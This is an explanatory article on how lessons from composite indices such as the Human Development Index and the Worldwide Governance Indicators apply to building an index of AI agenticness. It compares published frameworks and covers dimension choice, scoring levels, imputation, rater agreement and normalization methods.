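# Building an AI agenticness index: lessons from composite indicators

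## What a composite index is, and what an agenticness index would combine

A composite index, or composite indicator, is a single number calculated from several indicators by a stated formula. An indicator is a concrete measurement or rating. Builders usually group their indicators under a few broad dimensions, convert them to a common scale and give each a weight, which sets how much it counts in the total. Governments, international bodies and newspapers use the results to compare countries on matters that no single measurement captures, such as competitiveness or sustainability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 composite indices.

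An agenticness index would apply the same arithmetic to AI systems. Several groups of researchers have argued that these systems differ in agenticness, the degree to which a system pursues complex goals and affects its surroundings with little human direction. Some proposed rules would depend on how agentic a system is, and a single score would suit those rules well. Whether the score would mean much depends on how well its builders handle problems that builders of country indices have worked on for decades.

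The best-known country index, the Human Development Index (HDI) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), combines three dimensions: health, education and standard of living. Life expectancy at birth measures health, and gross national income per head measures standard of living. Education has two indicators, the average years of schooling of adults aged 25 and over and the years of schooling that a child entering school can expect. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, UNDP normalizes these figures and takes the geometric mean of the three dimension scores. A result of 0.800 or more counts as very high human development and one below 0.550 as low. Estonia scored 0.904 this year and ranked 37th, with a life expectancy of 79.5 years, 15.3 expected and 13.6 average years of schooling, and an income of $41,653 per head, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia holds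 37th place in UN human development ranking* (2026).

UNDP created the index to argue that economic growth alone is a poor test of a country's development. Its description, *Human Development Index (HDI)*, suggests questioning national policy by asking how two countries with the same income per head can end up with different human outcomes. Much of the public attention goes to the ranks instead. In *Global utvikling i krabbegir*, Zachrisen (2026) told Norwegian readers that South Sudan had come last and that Norway had slipped to second, behind Iceland. Iceland's score was 0.002 higher than Norway's.

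### The case for one number, and the case against

People build composite indices because they attract attention and make comparison easy. Sharpe, quoted in the OECD Handbook, calls supporters of these indices aggregators. They think a summary figure can capture something real and that a bottom line attracts the media and, through the media, policymakers. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Excluding the pandemic years, this was the slowest progress since the index began. That finding would be harder to state briefly using four separate series that move at different speeds.

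Sharpe's non-aggregators would stop at publishing a good set of indicators, because they regard the weights that combine the set into a single figure as arbitrary. The OECD Handbook also records a related objection from official statisticians, that one number of doubtful significance hides a great deal of careful data work. The Handbook adds that a composite can hide serious failings in one dimension, that a builder can tune it to support a favored policy, and that whatever is hard to measure tends to be left out. It attributes part of the skepticism about composites to builders who do not publish their methods and basic data.

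The Nature Relationship Index, introduced in the 2026 Human Development Report, shows how a composite score can hide differences between countries. It assesses whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded in 152 countries and territories. Countries with low HDI average 0.62 and countries with very high HDI average 0.61. UNDP's press release, *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, explains how the two groups reach such similar scores. People in poorer countries tend to live closer to nature, and their economies harm the environment less. Richer countries emit more per person but tend to offer more open public space in cities and stronger protection of habitats. A minister in either group would learn almost nothing from the score about what to fix, though UNDP did print the explanation next to the number, which helps people who read it.

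The OECD Handbook does not try to settle this dispute. It compares composites to mathematical models, whose construction depends more on the modeler's craft than on accepted scientific rules, and says a composite's justification lies in its fitness for a purpose and its acceptance by peers. Part of the dispute can be tested by changing the weights. If the ranking hardly moves, arbitrary weights do little harm to it, but if countries (or AI systems) change rank under equally defensible weights, the non-aggregators have a strong case.

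### The ten steps

The Handbook recommends an ideal sequence of ten steps. They give an order of work for an agenticness index too:

1. Theoretical framework: define the thing to be measured and its sub-groups.
2. Data selection: choose indicators that are sound, measurable and relevant.
3. Imputation of missing data: fill the gaps, and estimate how reliable the filled values are.
4. Multivariate analysis: study how the indicators move together, and check that against the framework.
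5. Normalization: put indicators with different units on a common scale.
6. Weighting and aggregation: choose weights and a formula, and decide whether strength in one dimension may make up for weakness in another.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: vary the choices, see how far scores and ranks spread, and find which choices cause it.
8. Back to the data: take the total apart again to see which indicators drive it.
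9. Links to other indicators: compare the index with existing measures.
10. Visualization: present the results clearly and accurately.

A choice at one step can limit the choices at another, so the builder also has to check that they fit together. The OECD Handbook warns, in describing the first step, that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured." By contrast, it says, economists and statisticians had worked on the framework behind gross domestic product for some 50 years, and economic theory supports using relative prices as the weights. Newer subjects lack this backing, and the Handbook expects their indices to be more subjective. Agenticness is newer than any of the Handbook's examples, and researchers have not yet agreed on what it consists of.

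### Competing lists of dimensions

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness means that it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a quantifiable objective, and long-term planning means that it makes decisions that depend on one another over time. The paper gives the example of a literature review, where someone using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text, while a more agentic system does all three once given the topic.

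*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, also divides agenticness into four components, but different ones: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. A system that is expert at any board game handles more environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. A human customer-service agent is more adaptable than a rule-based system, because people can deal with unforeseen requests. The paper finds no clear line between agents and other AI systems, so it treats agenticness as a matter of degree along several dimensions.

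Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science and settle on autonomy, efficacy (the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which concerns agents built on large language models, instead uses preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. It also proposes legal ceilings on agency and insurance priced according to agency, and a regulator might want a measure of agency for both.

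All four lists include something close to acting without a human in the loop, and all four mention goals in some form. They otherwise differ in ways that would change scores. For example, Chan and colleagues regard many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots work inside the factory and affect only the product. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list, the same robots would score well on autonomy, regardless of their other scores.

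Physical form is another point of dispute. Shavit and colleagues do not tie agenticness to it and hold that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a system more efficacy if it acts on physical objects. The two groups also treat generality differently. Shavit and colleagues call it conceptually distinct from agenticness, although their definition of goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals a system can achieve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality one of their four dimensions, though they grant that it is not explicit in every definition they surveyed. A builder who adopts one of these lists takes a side in these disputes before choosing any weights, and weighting cannot restore a dimension that the list leaves out.

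An agenticness index would also differ from the HDI in that a high score may not be good. Shavit and colleagues describe ways in which agenticness makes a system more useful, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless people have contained the system's reach, limited its capabilities and aligned them robustly.

### The Kasirzadeh–Gabriel levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list is the most convenient of these for trying out an index, because it comes with graded levels and ratings of real systems. The levels below are from the April 2025 version; they published a later version, titled "Agentic profiles for effective AI governance", in *Nature* in August 2026. Each dimension runs from 0 to 5. The "principal" is the person or group that directs the system.

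| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Only observes | Pursues no goal | Performs no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the rest needs direct oversight | Constrained impact in a simulation | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Constrained impact through people, or intermediate impact in a simulation | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a set of closely related tasks |
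| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs input on critical decisions | Constrained physical impact, intermediate impact through people, or comprehensive impact in a simulation | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that call on different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive impact through people | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Covers most human cognitive domains |
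| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Comprehensive physical impact | Generates its own goals without bound and interprets vague ones | Covers all human cognitive tasks |

The autonomy scale adapts the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive efficacy from separate judgments of how much a system can change its environment and how consequential that environment is. If the impact grades are numbered 1 to 3 (constrained, intermediate, comprehensive) and the environments 1 to 3 (simulated, mediated by people, physical), every level above zero in their grid equals impact plus environment minus 1. A system with constrained impact in the physical world therefore gets 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, the same as one with intermediate impact that works through people. The efficacy level is thus already a small composite index with equal weights, in which one step of environment offsets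 one step of impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid initial guidance and accept that the relative weights of the environments may need adjusting.

The grid also has a gap between mediated environments, where the system reaches the outside world only through people, and physical ones, where it handles tangible objects. Software that deletes a live database or sends a payment on its own fits neither category well.

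They then rate four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses its moves without oversight, but people start and end the games. It can affect only a simulated board. Its one goal is to maximize its chance of winning, which takes a complex sequence of moves. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot with no tools, gets a 2 for autonomy because people must start each task and check the output, and a 2 for efficacy because it can affect the world only by influencing its readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer and carry out long sequences of actions, so it scores one level higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality. Waymo's self-driving car handles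 traffic without a human driver, though it may request remote help in unusual cases, and it has to balance safety, speed and the passenger's comfort. It gets a 2 for generality because it only drives.

These systems are old, so they serve here only as a worked example, not as a guide to what AI can do in late 2026. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up the levels or rank the four systems. They draw each system as a four-cornered figure, which they call an agentic profile, and they stress that a profile changes when someone gives the same model new tools or deploys it differently.

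Such a total requires an assumption about the distance between levels, which the ratings do not provide. The levels form what the OECD Handbook calls an ordinal scale, in which a 4 is more than a 3 but by no defined amount. Relabelling levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 would not contradict any definition in the table, but it would change every average that included a 4 or a 5. Averaging the levels as they stand makes the strong assumption that all steps are equal, both within a dimension and between dimensions. But the step from 3 to 4 in autonomy takes a system from needing input on critical decisions to managing alone in certain circumstances, while the same step in generality takes it from several domains to most of human cognition.

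Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point to measures that would give more than a ranking. One could measure goal complexity by the length of the tasks a system completes reliably, with human effort on the same tasks as the baseline, and efficacy by "empowerment", which reflects how far an agent's actions can influence what it will later perceive. They describe choosing and validating such measures as a significant undertaking that has yet to be done. Meanwhile, averaging the levels in the table means treating the steps between them as equal.

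## Deciding what the index measures and who scores it

After choosing the dimensions, a builder still has to say how the indicators relate to the thing they measure. Statisticians distinguish between reflective and formative indexes. In a reflective index, the indicators are symptoms of one underlying trait that nobody can observe directly. For example, a doctor who suspects an infection may check temperature, white blood cells and fatigue, because an infection would affect all three. In a formative index, the indicators together make up the thing being measured, so no underlying trait has to exist. The HDI is formative because UNDP counts schooling as part of human development, so longer schooling itself raises a country's human development.

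Reflective and formative indexes can be told apart by whether their indicators should move together. If the trait behind a reflective index rises, all of its indicators should rise too, apart from noise. In a formative index, a rise in one indicator raises the total by definition, even if the others don't change.

The difference matters most when a builder wants to drop an indicator. Symptoms of one trait are largely interchangeable, so dropping one of ten loses some precision but still leaves a measure of the same trait. Symptoms should also correlate, so one that does not correlate with the rest probably reflects something else and should be dropped. Neither rule works for a formative index. Without life expectancy, the HDI would measure something other than human development, however closely life expectancy tracks income. A low correlation is no reason to drop an ingredient, since the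 ingredient may add information the others lack.

A reflective index can be wrong, either because no single trait underlies its indicators or because they track a trait other than the intended one. The definition of a formative index fixes what it measures, so it cannot be wrong in this sense, but it can still be useless. Its builder has to justify every component by argument, with only limited help from statistics.

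### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) are a long-running reflective index, and their builders have had to defend them on this point. The WGI rate more than 200 economies on six dimensions. Two concern how governments gain and lose power (voice and accountability, and political stability), two concern how well governments make and carry out policy (government effectiveness and regulatory quality), and two concern respect for institutions (the rule of law and control of corruption). *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which draws more than 400 indicators from 35 sources. Fourteen sources survey households or firms, and 21 collect expert judgments. All of them record perceptions, partly because corruption leaves few written records and partly because laws may differ from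 what officials do.

In an earlier methodology paper with the same title, Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, set out the statistical model, whose basic structure the current version keeps. For each dimension separately, the model assumes that

score = α + β × (g + ε)

The score is what one source gives one country, and g is the country's true, unobserved level on that dimension. The model treats each source's score as an effect of g. The terms α and β convert g into the source's own units, and ε is the source's error. That error comes both from experts' mistakes and from questions that capture only part of the dimension, such as a question about bribery among elected officials when the dimension covers all corruption. The published estimate of g is a weighted average of the rescaled scores, with more weight on sources with smaller errors.

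In *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, Thomas (2010) questioned whether the indicators have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they purport to measure. Thomas thought this question more fundamental than other critics' complaints about bias and scores that were hard to compare. If the indicators lack construct validity, researchers and policymakers may be using the wrong data and not merely poor data. Validity differs from reliability, which means getting the same result on repeated trials. A bathroom scale may reliably show the same weight each time, but it is not a valid measure of height.

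The article appeared online in July 2009, and the WGI's builders completed their reply the same month. In *Response to “What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?”*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009) break construct validity into parts. Content validity requires a clear definition that fits some theory. Convergent validity requires the measure to correlate with whatever it should under that theory, and discriminant validity requires it not to correlate with whatever it shouldn't. They reject all of these as tests of the WGI.

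On definitions, they answer that scholars have never agreed on what governance is, so waiting for agreement would stop anyone from measuring it. They also point to "free entry" in the market for governance indicators, meaning that a critic with a better definition can build a rival measure, show that it gives different results and try to persuade the profession.

Kaufmann and colleagues respond on correlations with a deliberately silly theory, that corruption is lower in countries whose names come early in the alphabet. The WGI's corruption measure would fail a test of convergent validity based on this theory, because its correlation with alphabetical rank was −0.06 in 2007. A "measure of corruption" made from the alphabetical rank of the World Bank's three-letter country codes would pass, with a correlation of 0.85. They also give the more serious example of a researcher who thinks that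 corruption matters for development. Convergent validity would lead this researcher to prefer the corruption measures that track income most closely, and any later test of the theory would then confirm it automatically. They add that Thomas could have run such correlations on their published data but had not done so in three years of work on the critique.

Their point about circularity is a good one, and it applies to an agenticness index. If a builder chose indicators because they predict accidents, it would be pointless to use the index to test whether agentic systems have more accidents. But the reply does not show that a builder can do without evidence of validity. The alphabet example works only because the theory is absurd. If a country where the police were known to demand bribes at every roadblock scored well on a measure of corruption, that would count against the measure.

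The freedom to publish a rival index is also a better answer to a scholar than to someone affected by the score. Kaufmann and Kraay note that the US Millennium Challenge Corporation uses the WGI, along with other indicators, to decide which countries are eligible for its aid. That freedom is of little use to a country that loses aid, and it would be of little use to a company whose license depended on an agenticness score.

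Langbein and Knack (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?*, found that the six dimensions appear to measure the same broad concept rather than distinct ones. Kaufmann and Kraay nevertheless decline to merge them into one governance score. They consider a combined score too broad to interpret, and they use many of their sources for several dimensions.

### Sources that copy one another

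The WGI model assumes that the sources make independent mistakes. In Kaufmann and Kraay's extreme example of how this can fail, one organization does its own research and another copies the result, so the index appears to have two sources but really has one. The weighting makes this worse, because the model takes agreement between sources as evidence that both are accurate and gives them more weight, even when they agree because they share mistakes and should get less.

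As a precaution, the builders leave out compilations of other people's ratings, such as Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, and average each source's questions on a dimension into a single input. Jiang and colleagues accept that the judgments of different experts may still overlap.

Nobody can measure shared error directly, because both the error and the true level of governance are unobserved, so Kaufmann and Kraay test for it indirectly. They check whether four commercial risk-rating firms agree more closely with one another than with two surveys of business managers, as they should if the firms' analysts copied each other. On five of the six dimensions there was hardly any difference, and agreement among the firms has not grown since 2005. Kaufmann and Kraay call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right. Managers and analysts may read the same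 newspapers, which would inflate both kinds of agreement, and the comparison would miss the shared error.

Critics also suspected a halo effect, in which raters think better of a government whose economy is doing well. In their 2007 reply, the builders found the evidence for this weak and suggested that good governance may itself produce the economic success, according to GSDRC's summary, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project Answering the Critics*.

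People who rate AI systems face both problems, probably to a greater degree. There are few independent accounts of what a new product does, so raters may all rely on the developer's documentation and the same demonstration videos. They may also give an impressive model high marks for autonomy, goals and generality, even if it has shown only one of them.

### Which kind of index agenticness needs

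There is a case for treating agenticness as a single trait with several symptoms. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) uses the word for the degree to which a system shows characteristics commonly associated with agents, and argues that these characteristics depend on one another. A system with a better memory can model its surroundings better, and one that learns better can form more complex goals. A stronger underlying model might also raise several dimensions at once, in which case their ratings would correlate much as symptoms do.

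Such a correlation can arise without a single trait, though, because one ingredient can help another. Education helps people earn more, for example, and the HDI is still formative. A more telling case is a chatbot that gets permission to edit a company's customer database. Its efficacy rises immediately, and it would be more agentic under most of the definitions surveyed so far. But its model hasn't changed, so there is no reason to expect its generality to change.

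Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings are also weak evidence, since they cover only four systems, that the dimensions are separate ingredients rather than symptoms of one trait. They rate Waymo's car above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy, level with it on goal complexity and below it on generality. If the dimensions were symptoms of one trait, the car's low generality would have to be explained as noise, but it is low because the car is built to drive.

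Agenticness is therefore best treated as formative across dimensions. A builder who dropped generality because it correlated poorly with the other dimensions would redefine agenticness in a way that favors self-driving cars.

Within a dimension, a reflective approach makes more sense. Autonomy could have several indicators, such as the number of steps a system takes between human interventions and the share of tasks it finishes without help. If both reflect autonomy, they should be correlated, and the builder can reasonably discard an indicator that isn't. The WGI team follows this procedure within each of its six dimensions but doesn't combine the dimensions. The builder of an agenticness index would have to combine them, and would need a different justification for doing so.

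### Three attempts to score agenticness

At least two researchers have already published scales that produce a number, and Bent has proposed a graded spectrum that does not.

| | Autonomous Agency Scale | Autonomous AI Scale | Bent's spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Cognitive autonomy, temporal persistence, environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness, goal formation | Autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool economy, self-revision, sociality, embodiment, world-model fidelity, economic throughput | Environmental interaction, goal-directed behavior, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, autonomy |
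| Scale for each | Levels 0 to 5, scored twice | 0 to 1 | Threshold, intermediate, advanced |
| How they combine | Two simple averages | Weighted geometric mean, plus separate level requirements | No total |

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) tries to measure how far a system directs itself, as opposed to how capable it is. It scores each dimension of self-direction from 0 to 5. A dormant system (0) does nothing unless someone invokes it, a responsive one (1) reacts to explicit triggers, and a conditioned one (2) follows preset rules or schedules. A contextual system (3) adapts to its circumstances within limits, a self-directed one (4) initiates actions from its own internal state, and a sovereign one (5) sets and revises its own goals. Every level of every dimension has a yes-or-no test that a rater can apply without seeing the code. In goal formation, for example, a system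 reaches level 3 if it adapts its subgoals to an assigned objective, and level 4 if it pursues long-term objectives that no user asked for.

Unusually, each dimension gets two scores. The active score describes the system while someone is using it, and the ambient score describes it while it is idle. Work that runs on a schedule earns an ambient 2, and a suitable response to an outside event earns a 3. To earn a 4, a system has to pass what Presgraves calls the Idle-Gap Test, which checks whether it still does something when there are no prompts, schedules or outside events. Presgraves averages the seven active scores and the seven ambient scores with equal weights and does not combine the two averages.

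This differs from autonomy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense. A coding agent that works alone for a day and then stops would do well on their autonomy scale, but its ambient score could be close to zero. Presgraves accepts this, and calls a system minimally agentic, in the scale's sense, if it can complete long tasks but never initiates anything. Social agency, creative agency and self-awareness have no clear counterpart among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions. Conversely, Presgraves's scale doesn't measure how consequential a system's actions are, which is much of what a regulator would want to know.

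Presgraves was the only rater of the six products and had developed one of them, a companion system called Airi, which came first in both bands. Presgraves based Airi's scores on about eleven months of direct interaction, but scored the other five systems from public documentation and product behavior as of May 2026. Airi's ambient scores also depend on a contestable judgment. The system runs partly on a timer, and scheduled activity normally earns only a 2. Presgraves argues that the timer only allocates computing time and that the content comes from Airi's internal state, but concedes that a rater who disagreed would cap the affected scores at 2.

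Presgraves discloses all of this and notes other limits. The scale was developed alongside the systems it was first meant to score, so a high score may partly reflect how well the scale fits those systems. Averaging assumes that the levels are evenly spaced and the dimensions equally important, and nobody has established either. The Airi ratings may still be right, but a reader cannot tell how much of Airi's lead comes from the system, the richer evidence or the rater.

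**The Autonomous AI Scale.** *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) is named after a scheme that ranks civilizations by the energy they can extract. It uses tasks and logs to score systems, whereas Presgraves relies on judgment. Autonomy, for instance, is the number of actions a system takes without interruption, up to a cap, averaged over a set of tasks. Generality is the share of task families in which average quality passes a threshold. Chojecki then rescales each of the ten results from 0 to 1.

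Chojecki calculates the overall index by raising each of the ten results to the power of its weight, multiplying them together and taking the root given by the sum of the weights. Self-revision has a weight of 1.5, embodiment 0.5 and the other eight 1 each, so the weights sum to 10 and the root is the tenth root. For software with no body, Chojecki sets the weight of embodiment to zero and raises planning, memory and tool economy to 1.25 each.

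Because the formula multiplies, a zero on any axis with a positive weight makes the whole index zero. Chojecki wants this, as a penalty for lopsided systems. It has an awkward consequence when combined with the levels, which have requirements of their own:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| AAI-0, fixed automation | Autonomy of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows; almost no planning; self-revision of zero |
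| AAI-1, agentic language model | Autonomy of at least 0.5 on bounded tasks; planning of at least 0.3; three or more tools with 60% success; self-revision of zero |
| AAI-2, self-improving AI | Steady self-improvement in one domain for a week; keeps 80% of its starting index for a week while software around it changes, with no human repairs |
| AAI-3, "baby AGI" | Self-improvement above a set rate in several domains; planning of at least 0.7; sociality of at least 0.5; finds and installs a new kind of tool that demonstrably helps |
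| AAI-4, full artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Matches human professionals in all task families; planning of at least 0.9; sociality of at least 0.7; competitive with expert teams on cost |

Systems on the two lowest levels must have zero self-revision, so they all have an index of zero. A fixed script would score the same as an agent that plans and handles several tools. The index can separate only systems that revise themselves, but a regulator would also want to tell apart many systems that don't.

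A system has to meet every requirement of a level to reach it, so excellent planning can't make up for poor coordination the way it can in the index. One system can therefore have a higher index score than another and still be at a lower level.

Some of the ten axes are hard to defend as components of agenticness. Economic throughput is the number of tasks completed per hour at a required quality, divided by the cost per hour. If a provider halved its prices, the score would rise even though the system had not changed. World-model fidelity measures how accurately a system assigns probabilities to checkable statements, and a question-answering system that cannot act could score very well on it. Both axes make sense for Chojecki's purpose of tracking progress toward AGI and beyond, but a builder who copied the formula to measure agenticness would include components chosen for that other purpose.

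To be placed on Bent's spectrum, a system must first qualify as an agent. It must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through planning over several steps, and keep a representation of its environment that persists between interactions. Simple chatbots do not qualify. Bent gives each qualifying system one of three levels on each of the five dimensions.

Bent applies this to four examples and calls the exercise purely illustrative. A standard robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold level for environmental interaction and goals. It is intermediate in temporal coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and in autonomy, because it can run for long periods and return to its charger. Learning is its weakest dimension, because it cannot improve through experience. Another example, an autonomous scientific research system, is theoretical. Bent leaves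 numerical scoring to future research on how to measure each dimension.

The three schemes agree on little. All of them include some form of memory or continuity over time, which is not one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions, and only one includes generality. Two competent builders could therefore both publish an "agenticness score" and mean quite different things by it. If anyone could publish an index, users would have several such scores and no guidance on which one to trust.

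### A catalogue with an entry test

An AI index does not have to produce scores. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, catalogues 30 products, with 45 fields of information on each, and does not combine the fields into a total. The fields include who makes a product, what tools it can use, when it asks for approval and how its developer has tested it.

They do use agenticness to decide which products get in. A product has to meet all four of their agency criteria:

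- Autonomy: it can do most of a task independently, though it may need human input on critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: it can take a high-level instruction and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- Environmental interaction: it can write to a computer, not only read from it, and can choose its tools.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

It must also meet impact and practicality criteria, for example by having a large developer and being publicly available. Staufer and colleagues started from 95 candidates.

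An entry test like this allows no compensation. A product that did very well on three of the agency criteria but failed the fourth would stay out, whereas an average would let the three strengths outweigh the weakness. The test also requires much less precision than a score, since the authors only have to decide whether a product passes. However, it leaves all 30 products unranked.

### Empty fields

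A scorer relying on the catalogue would also lack information, especially about safety. Eight of the fields concern safety, giving 240 entries across 30 products, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Across all 1,350 entries, they found none for 227. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

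The authors use three labels for empty entries. "None found" means they found no public information, "None" means they confirmed the feature is absent, and "Not applicable" means the question makes no sense for that product. All three can easily become zeros in a spreadsheet. A zero may be correct for "None", but for "None found" it treats a lack of public information as proof that the feature is absent. A company that tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing would get the same score as one that never tested.

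Filling gaps in data with estimates is called imputation. Suppose a product has levels of 4 for autonomy, efficacy and generality, but no information is available on its goal complexity. If other products average 3 on goal complexity, using that figure gives the product an average of 3.75. Using its own average on the other three dimensions gives 4.0. Levels run from 0 to 5, so the true average could be anywhere from 3.0 to 4.25, and scoring the gap as zero gives the lowest of these. Under a formula that multiplies the levels, like Chojecki's, a zero would make the whole score zero, whatever the other three levels were.

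More careful methods predict the missing value from what is known about the product, or fill the gap several times with different plausible values to see how much the total varies. Whether any of these methods works depends on why the value is missing, and the gaps in the catalogue are not random. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety fields of enterprise products, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Filling an enterprise product's gaps with an average based mostly on chat products would assume that the two groups behave alike, even though they differ in how much safety information they publish.

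The WGI has a different kind of gap in its data because some surveys do not run every year. Jiang and colleagues carry the latest result forward until a new one arrives, except where a source has fundamentally changed its method. This is reasonable for courts and civil services, which tend to change slowly, but it would be risky for an AI product, whose developer can change the model or add a tool at any time.

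For a first agenticness index, the safest course is probably to mark missing scores as missing and report the range of totals the product could have. If that range is wide enough to change the product's rank, the rank is unknown. When an indicator doesn't apply to a product, the builder should instead leave it out of that product's total and spread its weight over the others, as Chojecki does in principle with embodiment.

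### Model, product or deployment

A scorer also has to decide whether to score a model (the trained network), a product (the model plus an interface, tools and a memory) or a deployment (the product as a particular customer has set it up).

A score for the model alone misses most of what makes a system agentic. Presgraves found that ChatGPT, as a product, mostly waits for its user, and gave it low scores even though its underlying model is capable. The same model could score quite differently in another product.

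Autonomy can also vary within a single product. HubSpot Breeze, which lets businesses build agents that work with customer records, is one of Staufer and colleagues' case studies. They describe its autonomy on a five-level scale, from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only observes. Breeze operates at levels 1 to 3 while someone is designing an agent. Once the customer has set the agent to start automatically whenever a record changes, it operates at level 5, although the company, product and model are the same. The agent's actions need approval by default, but the customer can change this, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

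The index should score deployments, each defined as a named model with a stated set of tools, permissions and approval settings on a stated date. Nobody can score every customer's setup, but the index's builder could publish two profiles for each product, one for the default settings and one for the most agentic configuration an ordinary customer can reach. The difference between the two would show how much more agentic a customer can make the product than it is by default.

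Existing projects differ in what they count as part of a system. Staufer and colleagues describe the most capable version that a user can readily configure, while Presgraves excludes capabilities that come only from third-party extensions. A builder who took ratings from both would be combining ratings of differently defined systems.

### How to tell whether raters agree

Two people who apply the same definitions to the same deployment should assign roughly the same levels. The simplest check is the share of cases in which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance, especially if most systems get the same level. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than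 expected by chance.

Suppose two raters each score 20 systems as either 3 or 4 for autonomy, and agree on 16 of them, or 80%. If each rater gave a 3 to 14 systems and a 4 to the other six, they would be expected to agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or only about 0.52.

On a scale from 0 to 5, a disagreement between 3 and 4 is less serious than one between 0 and 5. Weighted kappa accounts for this, but someone has to decide how much worse the larger disagreement is, which again requires judging how far apart the levels are. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. A builder should calculate agreement separately for each dimension, because raters may easily agree on whether a system has write access but struggle to agree on how complex its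 goals are.

No such figure exists for the Autonomous Agency Scale because it had only one rater. Presgraves states that agreement between raters is unknown and invites others to rescore the systems. Staufer and colleagues used a better process, dividing their catalogue among seven members of their team. Each filled in particular fields for every product, so that one person applied the same standard throughout, and at least one other annotator then reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or under 3%, and settled them by discussion.

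That is reassuring about the catalogue, but it does not predict how well people would agree on levels of agenticness. Many of the fields are factual, such as a product's release date or its developer's legal name, and reviewing a colleague's entry is easier than filling in a blank one. A proper test would have at least two people rate each system without seeing each other's answers, and calculate agreement before any discussion. None of the raters should have a stake in a system on the list.

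A high kappa would not solve the copying problem. Two raters who have read only the developer's launch announcement may agree perfectly and both be wrong. Giving them different evidence would help. For example, one could work from the documentation while the other uses the product for a week. Their agreement would probably fall, but it would be better evidence about the system because it would depend less on the announcement.

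## Putting different indicators on one scale

Suppose the raters agree that a system can complete tasks of 600 minutes and use four tools. If the index simply averaged 600 and 4, task length would dominate the result, and recording it as 10 hours would reduce its influence even though the system hadn't changed. Normalization solves this problem, but every method loses some information, and the choice of method can change which system ranks first.

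### Four methods

In these formulas, x is a system's value on one indicator.

| Method | Formula | Preserves | Discards | Effect of an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | Position of x in the sorted list | Order | Distances and levels | None on the other ranks |
| Z-scores | (x − mean) / standard deviation | Relative distances | Absolute levels | Gets an extreme score and squeezes the others together |
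| Min–max | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Relative distances | Absolute levels | Becomes one end of the scale and squeezes the others together |
| Fixed goalposts | (x − lower goalpost) / (upper − lower goalpost) | Relative distances and absolute levels | Differences beyond the goalposts, if the builder caps scores | None on the other scores |

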